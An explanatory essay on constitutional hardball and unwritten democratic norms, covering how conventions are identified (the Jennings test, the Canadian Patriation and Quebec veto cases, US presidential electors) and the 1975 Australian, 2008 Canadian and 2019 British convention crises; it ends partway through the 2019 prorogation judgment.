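# Constitutional Hardball and the Erosion of Unwritten Democratic Norms

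## What unwritten norms do and what constitutional hardball is

Democracies depend partly on unwritten norms, which are shared expectations about how officials will use their legal powers. The law gives officials wider powers than they normally use, and these norms explain much of the difference. No court would enforce them. Constitutional hardball is political action that stays within the law but breaks or strains these norms.

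President Donald Trump's dismissal of FBI director James Comey in May 2017 is one example. No statute restricts the president's power to remove an FBI director. But the director serves a ten-year term, meant to outlast any one presidency, and presidents were expected to remove a director only for very good reasons and never in a way that looked like pressure on an investigation. At the time, the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and the Russian government.

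In *Constitutional Crisis and Constitutional Rot* (2017), the legal scholar Jack Balkin compares Donald Trump's firing of FBI director James Comey with Bill Clinton's firing of William Sessions over ethics violations. Both presidents used the same legal power, so the difference has to lie in their reasons and in the effect on the FBI's independence. Balkin adds that proof of an intent to obstruct the Russia investigation would have made Comey's firing a crime. Whether a dismissal is legal therefore matters, but establishing that it is leaves most of the argument unresolved.

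Political scientist Steven Levitsky gave a working definition of a norm in *Democratic Norms*, an interview on the podcast Civics 101. He described it as an unwritten rule that all the relevant players follow and know they will face consequences for breaking. Those consequences are political, such as lost cooperation or later reprisal. Scholars call a norm a constitutional convention when officials treat it as binding and it has a constitutional reason behind it.

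### Tushnet's definition and his theory

The term "constitutional hardball" comes from the law professor Mark Tushnet. In *Constitutional Hardball*, Tushnet (2004) applied it to moves by legislatures and executives that existing constitutional doctrine allows "without much question" but that are in tension with "pre-constitutional understandings", the assumptions that go without saying while a system works. His examples came from both American parties. House Republicans impeached Clinton. Senate Democrats filibustered George W. Bush's judicial nominees, using the Senate's debate rules to stop a vote. Republicans in Colorado and Texas tried to redraw congressional districts mid-decade, in 2003.

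By this definition, an act is constitutional hardball if it is legally defensible, it conflicts with settled understandings, and the stakes are extremely high, by which Tushnet means control over the national government as a whole. The legal element is looser than "without much question" suggests, because in another summary of the same essay Tushnet describes hardball as defensible "though sometimes only barely so". For anyone who has to decide whether to go along with it, an act that any court would uphold is different from one that a clever lawyer could just about defend.

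People who play hardball are, in Tushnet's phrase, "playing for keeps" because they expect defeat to be a serious and perhaps permanent setback. He argues that hardball is a symptom of constitutional transition, and that people play it when they see a chance to install a new constitutional order, a set of deep institutional arrangements that will outlast the immediate dispute. He reads the events around *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court asserted its power to strike down statutes, as an early example.

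This explains why politicians would throw away goodwill that they might need later. But Tushnet dates the current American transition from about 1980, and a transition that lasts for decades is hard to distinguish from a permanent condition. In *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), Fishkin and Pozen mainly argue that Republicans have played more hardball than Democrats, but they also drop the link to new constitutional orders. They accept that hardball may be more likely when an order is contested, but they think it happens at other times too. Their view seems better, if only because an observer can check whether an act is lawful and departs from past practice, but can't check at the time whether a new constitutional order is coming.

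A condition that Tushnet added later has the same defect. In a 2023 interview, published in 2025 in Wake Up To Politics' *Playing Constitutional Hardball*, he said that politicians try out "wacko" ideas all the time and that only the ones that take hold matter. By that standard, even the attempts to overturn the 2020 presidential election did not qualify, because they failed. A historian can apply this standard in hindsight, but an official deciding whether to sign something cannot know whether it will take hold.

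Fishkin and Pozen also make the vague phrase "pre-constitutional understandings" more precise. They count a tactic as constitutional hardball if it violates or strains a constitutional convention for partisan ends, or if it tries to shift the settled meaning of the constitution in an unusually aggressive or self-entrenching way, without the years of public argument that such changes normally take. Many liberals saw the early lawsuits against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, as hardball of the second kind. Filing a lawsuit is ordinary, but these suits rested on a distinction between activity and inactivity that most lawyers had thought baseless. Conservatives made a similar complaint about Obama's programs to defer the deportation of millions of immigrants. In both disputes the accused side probably believed its reading of the constitution, but a sincere act can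 still be hardball. Fishkin and Pozen are explicit that an act is not wrong just because it is hardball.

### Forbearance and mutual toleration

In *The Crisis of American Democracy* (2020), an essay that builds on their book *How Democracies Die*, Levitsky and his co-author Daniel Ziblatt argue that two norms usually stop politicians from doing this. Mutual toleration is accepting that political opponents are legitimate and may govern if they win. Forbearance is choosing not to use a legal power to the full.

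Their list of American powers shows how much depends on the second norm. The president can pardon whomever she wants. With a majority in Congress, she can enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats with allies. Congress can refuse to fund the government, and the Senate can reject every nominee for the cabinet and the courts. The House can impeach on nearly any ground, since there is little agreement on what "high crimes and misdemeanors" are. If everyone lawfully did all of this at once, the government could not function.

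Forbearance depends on toleration. A politician who thinks the other party is merely wrong can risk leaving a power unused, because losing means trying again in a few years. Leaving it unused looks stupid to a politician who thinks the other party is an enemy of the country. Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that parties accept defeat only when they expect it not to ruin them and see a reasonable chance of winning later. Parties that lose either belief start to use unfair tactics.

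In their account of the American norms, the parties learned to tolerate each other only after Republicans abandoned Reconstruction, the attempt to build a multiracial democracy after the Civil War, and left Southern Democrats free to strip Black citizens of the vote. Black turnout in the South fell from 61 percent in 1880 to 2 percent in 1912. Restraint between parties can rest on an agreement to exclude a group of people, so the fact that a norm has kept the peace is some evidence in its favor but not enough to justify it.

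Better drafting could remove some of the need for forbearance. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution allowed rule by decree in vaguely defined emergencies, and a more careful text would have been safer. But Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021), in *Democracy by Deterrence*, call constitutions "inherently incomplete contracts". Nobody can list in advance every good reason to pardon a prisoner, dismiss an official or reject a nominee. Drafters can grant such powers broadly and rely on the holder's restraint, or grant them narrowly and risk leaving a government without them in an emergency. They can also have judges review every use, but then the judges hold the wide discretion and must show restraint themselves.

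Even when a rule is exact, outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials are following it. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, gives the example of a prosecutor who charges an opposition politician. Whether that is an abuse depends on the evidence and on whether the prosecutor would have charged anyone else on the same evidence, which most citizens are in no position to know.

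Ingham also criticizes the standard definition of forbearance. In their book, Levitsky and Ziblatt describe it as avoiding acts that respect the letter of the law but obviously violate its spirit, or purpose. Ingham replies that whether an act violates a rule's spirit is a poor guide to whether it endangers democracy. If every senator voted to abolish the filibuster, the vote would arguably violate the spirit of the Senate, which exists partly to slow majorities down, but there would be no reason to fear for democracy. He also objects that the definition can make the theory that breaking norms causes democratic decline circular. The British Crown may legally appoint anyone as prime minister, but an unwritten norm requires it to choose a member of Parliament who can command a majority in the House of Commons. If the Crown ignored the norm and nobody enforced it, Britain would already have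 stopped being a democracy, so calling the breach a cause of the decline would explain nothing.

He therefore defines forbearance as refraining from "actions of uncertain legitimacy". These are acts that do comply with democracy's rules, written and unwritten, but that people do not generally know to comply. The harm comes through what citizens learn about each other:

- Rulers obey the rules partly because they expect mass resistance if they don't, and each citizen will resist only if enough others seem likely to join.
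- After an act of uncertain legitimacy, some citizens protest and others accept it, many of them in good faith.
- Each group suspects the other of caring more about its party than about the rules.
- Everyone then lowers their estimate of how many people would turn out against a real abuse, and so becomes less willing to turn out themselves.

This is a theoretical argument, not a measured effect, but one advantage is that an observer need not settle whether the Senate broke a norm still in force when it refused the Supreme Court nominee Merrick Garland a hearing in 2016. Widespread doubt on the point is enough to cause the damage. The drawback is that opponents can stir up doubt about almost anything, and an official who always gave way to doubt would give up many legitimate acts. Ingham accepts this and thinks forbearance is sometimes the wrong choice even for people whose only aim is to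 protect democracy.

### What hardball is not

Unlawful acts are a separate problem, and someone can often challenge them in court. The most extreme case is what Balkin calls a constitutional crisis, when the constitution is about to fail at its central task of keeping conflict inside politics. One form of crisis is open defiance, as when officials announce that they will not obey the constitution or a court order. Richard Nixon would have caused such a crisis in 1974 if he had refused to hand over the Watergate tapes, but he complied. People who play hardball, by contrast, insist that they are following the law. Balkin thinks this insistence is valuable even when insincere, because it sends the dispute back to the courts or to ordinary politics.

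An act can also be illegal without being hardball. Fishkin and Pozen give the example of the Obama administration's surveillance programs, some of which may have been unlawful. The programs were controversial, but they did not upset the rules for how the parties and branches deal with one another.

That is also roughly how Fishkin and Pozen separate hardball from ordinary hard bargaining. Insults, most policy proposals and strategic lawsuits are normal politics, however obnoxious. To count as hardball, a tactic has to disturb the "machinery of government", meaning the working relations between branches or parties, or attempt the kind of aggressive constitutional change described above. A senator who trades a vote for a bridge is bargaining. Fishkin and Pozen do count as hardball the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, which a Republican Congress used to gain leverage over Clinton in budget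 talks. The law professor David Bernstein objected that a shutdown takes a stubborn president as well as a stubborn Congress. His point is fair, and Fishkin and Pozen admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

Shugerman (2019), in *Hardball vs. Beanball*, thinks the category is too broad at its other end. In baseball, hardball is rough but legitimate play, while a beanball is a pitch thrown to injure the batter. He classes voter ID laws and extreme gerrymandering (drawing districts to favor one party) as beanball because they deny voters a say in elections. The analogy is imperfect because a beanball breaks the rules of baseball, while American courts have let many such laws and maps stand. But he is right that lawful tactics differ in kind as well as in roughness, and that using a single word for all of them hides this difference.

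Constitutional rot is Balkin's term for a condition of the whole political system, rather than a single act like hardball. It is the slow decay of the features that keep a democratic republic healthy, so that government answers less to the public and officials serve themselves and a small set of backers. He names four things that speed it up: loss of trust, polarization, economic inequality, and policy disasters such as the Iraq War. A healthy system can survive an isolated act of hardball, but repeated hardball worsens rot, and in *The Big Picture* (2025) Balkin argues that rot in turn produces more hardball. He regarded the Comey firing as a symptom of rot. The idea is useful as a warning against judging each act alone, but it is hard to test because nearly any bad political news can count as evidence of rot.

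### The order of the questions

Someone who has to judge a particular act can take the questions in this order:

1. Is the act lawful?
2. Is there an unwritten norm that covers it?
3. Does the act break that norm, or only strain it?
4. Will the other side answer in kind?
5. How dangerous is the act, alone and together with the likely answer?
6. Is there a justification good enough to outweigh the danger?
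7. What remedy fits?

For Texas in 2025, the first question is quickly answered. Governor Greg Abbott asked a special session of the legislature to redraw the state's congressional districts, and Trump reportedly wanted five more Republican seats from the new map. As Wake Up To Politics explained, neither the Constitution nor any federal law forbids new maps in mid-decade, but states normally draw them once, after the census. Texas had departed from that practice in 2003, but it was then replacing a court-drawn map, which gave the legislature at least a nonpartisan reason to want its own. The second and third questions are therefore open to argument. The fourth was easier, because Governor Gavin Newsom of California was already threatening to redraw his state's map in reply. California had given the job to an independent commission, a remedy that reformers recommend, and Newsom proposed to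 do away with it.

The same sequence of questions applies when an official asks an AI system to draft a dismissal letter or a district map. Proposals for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, address the first question. The answer to that question was yes for the Texas map and, on its face, for Comey's dismissal. A system that stops there skips the other six questions and would give the same help with a serious grab for power as with a harmless break from custom.

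## How to establish that an unwritten rule exists

An official accused of constitutional hardball can usually reply that the act was lawful and that the rule it supposedly broke never existed. Statutes and case law settle most disputes about legality, but they are little help in deciding whether an unwritten rule exists. Lawyers in Britain and the Commonwealth, where much of the constitution is unwritten, have developed a method for deciding this. Much of its detail comes from two Canadian cases of the early 1980s.

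### Dicey's line between law and convention

In an 1885 textbook, the English jurist A. V. Dicey drew the basic distinction between constitutional rules that courts enforce, which are law in the strict sense, and those they don't, which are conventions. He saw conventions as a kind of ethics for people who hold legal powers. For example, the British monarch has the legal power to refuse assent to a bill that Parliament has passed, but by convention never does so.

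Dicey also argued that politicians obey rules no court will enforce because anyone who broke a convention would soon have to break a law as well. For example, a government that did not summon Parliament for a year would lose its legal authority to raise some taxes and keep an army. This explanation works for that case but for few others. A minister who publicly attacks a cabinet decision and refuses to resign breaks a convention, but this need not lead to anything illegal. Ivor Jennings, a later constitutional scholar, thought the distinction between laws and conventions mattered little, because both depend in the end on general acquiescence.

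Another objection is that judges often use conventions to work out what a legal power means. Sirota (2026) argues that Canada's Supreme Court should have said frankly in its 2014 ruling on Senate reform that conventions bear on how it interprets the constitutional text. The court instead appealed to the constitution's "architecture", a notion Sirota thinks too vague to show which conventions count. In *The Place of Constitutional Conventions in the Constitutional Architecture, and in the Courts*, Macfarlane (2022) notes that the ruling led several scholars to ask whether some conventions now have legal status. India's Supreme Court had gone further in 1993, when it treated a convention about appointing judges as binding law.

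Dicey's line is therefore blurred, but it is still useful for predicting whether a court will help. It doesn't indicate how serious a breach is. Canada's Supreme Court has said that breaking some conventions would be tantamount to a coup d'état, which is far more serious than breaking most statutes.

### The Jennings test

Jennings proposed three questions for deciding whether a convention exists: what the precedents are, whether the people involved believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. He thought one precedent with a good reason may be enough, but a long string of precedents without a reason proves nothing unless the people involved clearly thought themselves bound.

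A useful precedent is an occasion when someone had a power and a motive to use it. Years when nobody wanted to use the power count for little. Plans abandoned for lack of a consent that the supposed rule required also count. Canada's 1925 election shows how much a single case can establish. Prime Minister Mackenzie King's party won fewer seats than the Conservatives, but no party had a majority, and King stayed in office until the new House of Commons could vote on his government. He had a good reason to stay, because in a parliamentary system the elected house, not the Crown's representative, decides who governs.

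Evidence of what officials believed is harder to find. The best evidence is a statement they made before the dispute began, especially one that limited their own side. Excuses are also useful, because an official who claims an exception admits that there is a rule. Silence is weaker evidence, as two old powers in Canada's constitution show. On paper, the British government could annul Canadian federal statutes, but in 1929 a conference of the governments concerned declared that it could no longer do so, and nobody has seriously disputed this since. The Canadian federal government has a similar power over provincial statutes, which it last used in 1943. It never made a comparable declaration, and it left the power in place when it rewrote much of the constitution in 1982, although the provinces would hardly have objected to its removal. Federal officials may have left the power unused for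 decades because they thought it was out of fashion, without believing that a rule forbade them to use it.

The reason for the rule has to be a principle of government that people on both sides could accept, such as federalism or the accountability of ministers to an elected house. In *The Patriation and Quebec Veto References*, Russell (2011) reduces the test to two requirements, a good principle and officials who feel ethically bound by the rule. He thinks the test's great merit is that it stops people from treating the search for a convention as merely a search for precedents. But a clever advocate can find a principle for almost any rule, so a reason with no record of anyone acting on it should count only as a proposal for a convention.

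### Patriation: a convention that the law did not contain

In 1980 Canada could not change important parts of its own constitution, because they were in British statutes that only the British Parliament could amend. That October, as Scott recounts in *The Canadian Constitutional Amendment Process*, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau's government proposed asking Britain for a final set of amendments. These would create a charter of rights and a procedure for amending the constitution within Canada, a change known as "patriation". Trudeau intended to go ahead without the provinces' consent. Ontario and New Brunswick supported him, and the other eight provinces opposed him.

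Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec took the matter to their own courts of appeal, which disagreed with one another. The Supreme Court of Canada gave the final ruling on September 28, 1981, in *Constitutional Amendment References 1981 (Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec)* (1981), usually known as the Patriation Reference. The judges held by seven votes to two that the law did not require the provinces' consent, but by six to three that a convention did. Only four of the nine judges were in both majorities, so only a minority of the court fully supported the famous conclusion that the plan was lawful but unconstitutional because it breached a convention.

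The six judges who found a convention went through Jennings's questions in order. For precedents, they reviewed 22 past changes to the constitution and relied on five, made between 1930 and 1964, that directly affected provincial powers. In all five cases, the provinces whose powers changed had agreed. The judges then looked at proposals that had failed. In 1951, Ontario and Quebec did not agree to a plan to let provinces levy some indirect taxes, so the federal government dropped it. Proposed amending formulas failed in 1960, 1964 and 1971 because the provinces did not agree.

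To show that officials felt bound, the judges relied mainly on a federal White Paper of 1965. It listed the principle that Parliament would not request an amendment directly affecting federal-provincial relations without consulting the provinces and getting their agreement. This is nearly ideal evidence, because the federal government wrote the paper and was the one the rule restrained. All the provinces had also seen the paper before publication and found it satisfactory. But its wording was cautious. According to the Library of Parliament, it said the principle had "gained increasing recognition and acceptance" since 1907. A Manitoba judge had objected that increasing acceptance is not the same as acceptance, but the Supreme Court majority disagreed.

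The reason for the rule was federalism. If the federal Parliament could have provincial powers rewritten whenever it liked, the provinces would hold those powers only by its permission.

The remaining question was how many provinces had to consent. The majority admitted that every successful precedent pointed to unanimity, yet it found that the convention required only a "substantial degree" of provincial consent. It declined to say how much that was, but held that two provinces out of ten were too few. It reasoned that politicians would have written a number into an amending formula if they had ever agreed on one, and that setting the number was their job. Critics replied that no precedent supported a rule requiring more than two provinces but fewer than ten. Dodek (2011) collects some reviews of the decision in *Courting Constitutional Danger*, including the constitutional lawyer Peter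 Hogg's verdict that the court's "first foray into political science" had not produced very satisfactory reasoning.

The critics are right that the court found a looser rule than its precedents supported, but the vagueness did not matter in this case. Two provinces were too few under either a rule of unanimity or any sensible reading of "substantial". A norm can clearly prohibit one act while leaving others in doubt, so someone judging a disputed act often doesn't need to work out the norm's exact limits.

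### The Quebec veto: when nobody else felt bound

In November 1981 Trudeau reached a deal with every province except Quebec. Quebec's government then went to court again, claiming that by convention no such amendment could pass without its consent. Quebec's Court of Appeal unanimously rejected the claim in April 1982. Ten days later the Queen proclaimed the new constitution, and in December the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim too.

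Quebec had some precedents for a veto, since the proposals of 1964 and 1971 both collapsed after it refused them. It also had a reason for one, as the only province with a French-speaking majority and the home of one of the country's founding peoples. Its difficulty was proving belief in the rule. Many people in Quebec thought the province had a special claim to a veto, but they rarely said so, according to the Library of Parliament. Quebec also had no document, comparable to the 1965 White Paper, in which the federal government or the other provinces had accepted its veto.

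The Supreme Court therefore decided the case on whether the politicians had believed they were bound, and avoided the question of principle. Russell considers this a failure of nerve. A ruling for Quebec would have meant that the new constitution, already in force and popular outside the province, had come about improperly. He also points out that the politicians' willingness to go ahead without Quebec was evidence that they did not feel bound, but this evidence existed only because they had done what Quebec was complaining about. If a breach can prove that there was no rule, nobody can ever break a convention. It is safer to fix a date before the dispute and look only at what people said and did up to then.

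A fair defense of the court is that a convention needs acceptance from the people it restrains, so one side cannot gain a veto just by feeling strongly that it deserves one. A 1996 federal statute later gave Quebec a veto in effect, and Russell thinks that one now exists by convention as well.

### Recognition without enforcement

A court can find that a convention exists without ordering anyone to follow it, as British judges showed in the 1975 Crossman diaries case. Richard Crossman, a Labour cabinet minister, kept a diary of cabinet meetings with his colleagues' knowledge. After his death, his executors planned to publish it, and the Sunday Times printed extracts. The Attorney General asked for an injunction because publication threatened the convention of collective responsibility, under which ministers may disagree in private but must support the cabinet's decision in public.

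The University of London's *A Classic Case in Public Law* (2014) describes how the constitutional lawyer H. W. R. Wade gave evidence that a true convention is an obligation "founded in conscience only". The judge, Lord Widgery, accepted this and said that the Attorney General would be in difficulty if he had nothing else to rely on. But the courts already protected private confidences, and Widgery extended that protection to cabinet discussions. Parry's *Case Comment* explains that he would stop publication where it breached a confidence, the public interest required secrecy, and no stronger public interest favoured publication. He refused the injunction because the discussions in the diaries were about ten years old and publishing them would no longer damage collective responsibility.

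In this reasoning, the convention explained why cabinet secrecy mattered and how disclosure could do harm, but the legal duty came from elsewhere. British judges have since been careful to go no further. The UK Supreme Court's 2017 case on leaving the European Union partly concerned the Sewel convention on consulting the devolved legislatures. In a passage quoted in vLex's *Attorney General v Jonathan Cape Ltd*, the court said that judges can recognize a convention while deciding a legal question but cannot rule on its operation or scope. By that standard the Canadian judges of 1981 went too far, since the provinces had asked them about the scope of a convention.

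Their ruling nevertheless had a large effect. Russell reports that when it came out, Trudeau's justice minister, Jean Chrétien, was threatening to use the legal permission and ignore the convention. Once Trudeau had read the ruling, he said he would have to meet the premiers. The agreement that followed included an amending procedure that Trudeau had repeatedly denounced. Scott adds that the British government might not have been able to get the original plan through its own Parliament after such a ruling.

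Hogg objected that an answer on convention could achieve only this political effect, and that unelected judges should not seek it. The judges also lacked a court's usual safeguards, since they had no line of earlier judgments to follow and heard no sworn testimony about what past ministers had believed. Dodek worries that politicians will keep trying to use courts in this way. These are good reasons for judges to hesitate, but they don't show that the judges' answer was wrong. They also apply less to a historian, legislator or official who asks the same questions and cannot impose the answer on anyone.

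### Does the test work in the United States?

American courts have no established doctrine of conventions, and federal judges do not give advisory opinions, so nobody could have put Manitoba's question to them. Keith Whittington (2013) nonetheless argues in *The Status of Unwritten Constitutional Conventions in the United States* that American politics has conventions too. Wilson (1992), in *American Constitutional Conventions*, had already described them as rules that judges cannot enforce but that, along with judicial doctrine and public opinion, regulate politicians.

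Presidential electors are the best example, and one that Dicey himself used. The Constitution has electors choose the president, and some of its framers expected them to use their own judgment. Parties soon began to nominate electors who would vote for the party's candidate. Almost all the precedents support a rule that electors must do so. The Supreme Court counted about 180 faithless votes out of more than 23,000, and over a third of those were cast in 1872, when a losing candidate died before the electors met. The electors' pledges show that they felt bound. As early as 1796, when an elector switched sides, a voter complained that he had chosen the man "to act, not to think". The reason for the rule is that the public expects its own votes to decide the election. By Jennings's test, the rule is clearly a convention.

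In 2016 three Democratic electors in Washington State voted for Colin Powell instead of Hillary Clinton, and the state fined each of them $1,000. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), all nine justices upheld the fines. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on the states' constitutional power to appoint electors and on two centuries of practice. Washington had a statute that required electors to keep their pledges, so the court did not enforce the convention directly. A state without such a law still depends on the unwritten rule.

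In *Historical Gloss, Constitutional Conventions, and the Judicial Separation of Powers* (2017), Curtis Bradley and Neil Siegel distinguish conventions from historical gloss, which is past practice that helps to settle what the constitutional text means. Kagan used the electors' record as gloss. The same record can support a legal rule in one argument and a political obligation in another. American lawyers, who are used to looking for law, may notice only the legal rule. Someone who finds that a practice has no legal force still has to ask whether it is a convention.

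Other American norms are harder to establish. Daphna Renan's *Presidential Norms and Article II* (2018) shows how far the modern presidency depends on norms that developed through practice and have kept changing. There have been fewer than fifty presidents, and many of the norms that restrain them are only a few decades old, so a disputed act may have only two or three real precedents. *Political Stare Decisis* lists the indecisiveness of single political events among the obstacles to treating them as precedents like court judgments. A court gives reasons and names a winner, whereas a president may back down because of a norm, a bad poll or a shortage of votes. The Jennings test still works, but it will often show only that a norm probably exists, and the conclusion will depend more on evidence that the actors believed they were bound.

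### How identification goes wrong

People often mistake a habit for an obligation. The reaction when someone breaks a pattern is better evidence of an obligation than the pattern itself. From 1944 to 1973, Canada's chief justices alternated between French speakers and English speakers. The pattern looked too regular to be an accident, and there was a plausible reason for it in a country with two official languages. It was less clear whether prime ministers thought they had to follow it, and more appointments in the same pattern could not have settled that. In 1984, one English speaker, Brian Dickson, succeeded another, Bora Laskin. If the prime minister feels a need to justify a departure like this and his own side is uneasy, there was probably a convention, but if only his opponents complain, the pattern may have been a habit that suited them.

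Precedents chosen after the fact are harder to spot, because each one may be genuine. The Patriation judges agreed about most of the history but disagreed about which parts counted. The majority considered only amendments that changed provincial powers, and the provinces had consented to all of those. The dissenters also considered amendments that affected the provinces in other ways, such as the changes to representation in Parliament in 1886 and 1915. Those changes altered the balance among the provinces, and no one asked the provinces to consent. The dissenters had some justification for including them, because the questions before the court mentioned federal-provincial relationships as well as powers. The choice of which cases count as similar often decides the result, so it is best to make that choice before looking at what happened in each case.

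In *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*, Josh Chafetz and David Pozen (2018) argue that norms usually decompose, and that politicians seldom destroy them by openly rejecting them. Officials reinterpret a norm while claiming to comply with it, and it gradually loses its power to restrain anyone. This is the kind of failure that matters most for constitutional hardball. Chafetz and Pozen think it can be worse than open defiance, which at least alerts people that something has changed.

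The two mid-decade maps in Texas are an example. In 2003 the legislature was replacing a court's map, so its defenders could argue that the custom against mid-decade redrawing protected only maps drawn by a legislature. That rule was narrower than most people had assumed, but not absurd. In 2025 the old map was the legislature's own, so even the narrower rule prohibited replacing it, and anyone claiming compliance needed a further exception.

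Politicians sometimes reinterpret a convention honestly, because conventions have no official text and a new situation may call for an exception that nobody had thought of. To distinguish honest from self-serving reinterpretation, researchers can check how the same politicians described the rule before it got in their way. They can also ask whether those politicians would accept the exception if their opponents claimed it in the same words and with the same result.

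## Convention crises in parliamentary systems, 1975 to the present

In Britain, Australia and Canada, the monarch, or a governor-general acting for the monarch, can legally appoint and dismiss ministers and open, suspend or dissolve Parliament. By convention, they use these powers only on the advice of a prime minister who has the confidence of the elected house, meaning majority support. The reserve powers are the few that they may use without that advice, or against it, when the normal system breaks down.

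Convention governs these powers because the written law describes a monarch who rules in person. Under Australia's 1901 constitution, which never mentions a prime minister, ministers hold office "during the pleasure of the Governor-General". The drafters expected everyone to know how cabinet government worked. But when politicians disagree about a convention, the legal text often permits what both sides are doing.

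### Australia, 1975

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate, which Australians also elect and which has almost the same legal powers. In 1975 two Labor seats in the Senate fell vacant. The states fill such vacancies, and since 1949 they had generally chosen someone from the departing senator's party. New South Wales appointed an independent. Queensland appointed a Labor member who openly opposed Whitlam and then took leave while the High Court considered a challenge to his appointment. His absence left the opposition with 30 votes to 29. A loyal Labor senator in the Queensland seat would have tied the vote and defeated the motion that started the crisis.

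On October 16, the Senate voted to defer the supply bills, which fund the daily running of government, until Whitlam agreed to an election. The opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, justified this by citing a scandal over the government's attempts to borrow money abroad. Whitlam refused to call an election because he believed only the lower house could make or unmake a government. The government had enough money to last until about the end of November.

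On November 11 Whitlam went to the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, to ask for a half-Senate election. Kerr dismissed him without warning and made Fraser caretaker prime minister, on condition that he get supply passed and call an election for both houses. The Senate passed the supply bills that afternoon, before Labor's leaders there had heard about the dismissal. The House then voted no confidence in Fraser by 64 to 54 and asked Kerr to bring Whitlam back. Kerr refused to see the Speaker, who was carrying the message, until he had dissolved both houses. On December 13 Fraser's coalition won 91 of the 127 seats in the House.

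Labor accused its opponents of breaking several conventions: that states replace a senator with someone from the same party, that the Senate does not block supply to a government with a majority in the House, and that a governor-general follows the prime minister's advice and warns him before taking drastic action. It added that Fraser should have resigned as soon as the House voted against him. Fraser and Kerr replied that Whitlam had broken an older convention, under which a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or call a general election.

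The Jennings test gives an awkward result on the supply question because each leader's earlier statements support the other side. In 1970 Whitlam, then in opposition, announced that Labor would vote against the budget in both houses to bring the government down, and in 1974 he called an election when the Senate threatened to block supply. But in March 1975 Fraser accepted that a government with a House majority was entitled to its full term unless something extraordinary happened. The principles also conflict, since responsible government favors the House and federalism favors a strong Senate.

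Precedent on filling Senate vacancies was much clearer, and a 1977 amendment wrote the convention into the constitution. Kerr's silence is also hard to defend. Even if a prime minister without supply has to go, the government still had almost three weeks of money, and a warning might have led Whitlam to advise an election himself. Kerr's excuse was that Whitlam, if warned, might have asked the Queen to dismiss Kerr first. That was a real possibility, and Whitlam had joked about it in October. But a governor-general who surprises his prime minister to keep his own job is no longer neutral.

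Kerr was more open with Buckingham Palace. The National Archives of Australia's *Kerr Palace Letters* describes 212 letters, most of them between Kerr and Sir Martin Charteris, the Queen's private secretary. Hocking, in *The Palace Letters Case*, recounts the four-year legal battle that secured their release in July 2020. The Queen had known for months that Kerr was considering dismissing Whitlam, according to InDaily's *Kerr told Queen about potential for Whitlam dismissal* (2020). But Kerr wrote after the dismissal that he had not told the palace of his decision in advance because "it was better for Her Majesty not to know", as quoted in RNZ's *'Palace letters' reveal details about Australia's 1975 constitutional crisis* (2020).

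That letter is fairly good evidence because Kerr was writing to the people who knew whether it was true, though he had an interest in saying it and may also have been writing for posterity. Hocking asks instead whether Kerr took a reply that Charteris sent 48 days before the dismissal as encouragement to act against the prime minister's advice. In another letter, a week before the dismissal, Charteris told Kerr that the reserve powers still existed but were for use only when no other course remained. Kerr could have read this as a caution or as approval. In either case, the Queen's secretary was discussing with Kerr whether he could remove an Australian prime minister, without the prime minister's knowledge.

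### Canada, 2008

Canada's crisis concerned prorogation, which ends a session of Parliament. Until the next session begins, neither house can meet, committees stop work and most unfinished bills die, but the government stays in office. A recess is milder because each house decides when to take its own, and committees can keep working. Dissolution ends the Parliament itself and leads to an election.

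Stephen Harper's Conservatives won the election of October 2008 without a majority. In late November his government proposed to abolish the public subsidies that the opposition parties relied on. The Liberals and the New Democrats agreed to form a coalition, with promised support from the Bloc Québécois, and planned to defeat Harper on December 8. On December 4 he asked the governor-general, Michaëlle Jean, to prorogue Parliament until January 26. She saw him for more than two hours and then agreed. By the time Parliament returned, the Liberals had a new leader. He supported a revised budget, and the coalition collapsed.

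Harper's defenders could say that he had won a confidence vote only days before the crisis began, so convention required Jean to take his advice. They could add that a coalition unable to survive seven weeks would have governed badly. The objection is that a governor-general follows a prime minister's advice because the prime minister has the confidence of the House, and Harper's advice was meant to stop the House from showing that he had lost it. By the same reasoning, any prime minister could avoid defeat by giving such advice a few days before a vote.

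Jean published no reasons, and people still disagree about what she decided. In litigation over a later prorogation, the Canadian government's lawyers maintained that she had attached conditions to her consent. The 2008 prorogation is a precedent for some discretion by the governor general only if she did so, rather than simply following Harper's advice.

### Britain, 2019

In the summer of 2019, Britain was due to leave the European Union on October 31, with or without an agreement. Prime Minister Boris Johnson thought a credible threat to leave without one would help him negotiate. Most members of the House of Commons opposed leaving that way. On August 28, on Johnson's advice, the Queen ordered Parliament prorogued from a date between September 9 and 12 until October 14.

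Johnson's official explanation for the prorogation was that he needed a new session for a new legislative program. According to an internal memorandum, prorogations usually lasted less than ten days and this one could last 34, but the party conferences would have taken up much of that time anyway. Johnson called the September sitting a "rigmarole" in a note on the memorandum. Parliament returned on September 3 and, before the prorogation began, passed a law requiring him to seek a delay to Brexit if it had approved neither a withdrawal agreement nor an exit without one.

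Judges disagreed about whether they could intervene. In the High Court in London, Burnett, Etherton and Sharp (2019) held in *Miller, R (On the Application Of) v The Prime Minister* that the matter was political and that they had no legal standard for judging it. A Scottish appeal court found the prorogation unlawful because Johnson's purpose was to avoid parliamentary scrutiny. The Supreme Court heard both cases together, and Hale and Reed (2019) gave the judgment of all eleven judges on September 24 in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister*.

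They never said that Johnson had broken a convention. Instead they found a legal limit, in the following steps:

1. Prorogation is a prerogative power, one that the Crown holds under the common law and not under a statute. Courts have decided how far such powers extend since 1611. Even if a choice within the limits is purely political, the position of the limits is a question of law.
2. No document defines this power, so its limits have to come from common-law principles.
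3. One of these is parliamentary sovereignty. A government that could prorogue Parliament for as long as it pleased could stop the supreme lawmaker from making law.
4. Another is that ministers answer to Parliament. A short prorogation does this little harm, but the harm grows with its length.
5. When a minister uses a statutory power in a way that obstructs a constitutional principle, courts already require a reasonable justification. The judges applied the same requirement to prorogation.

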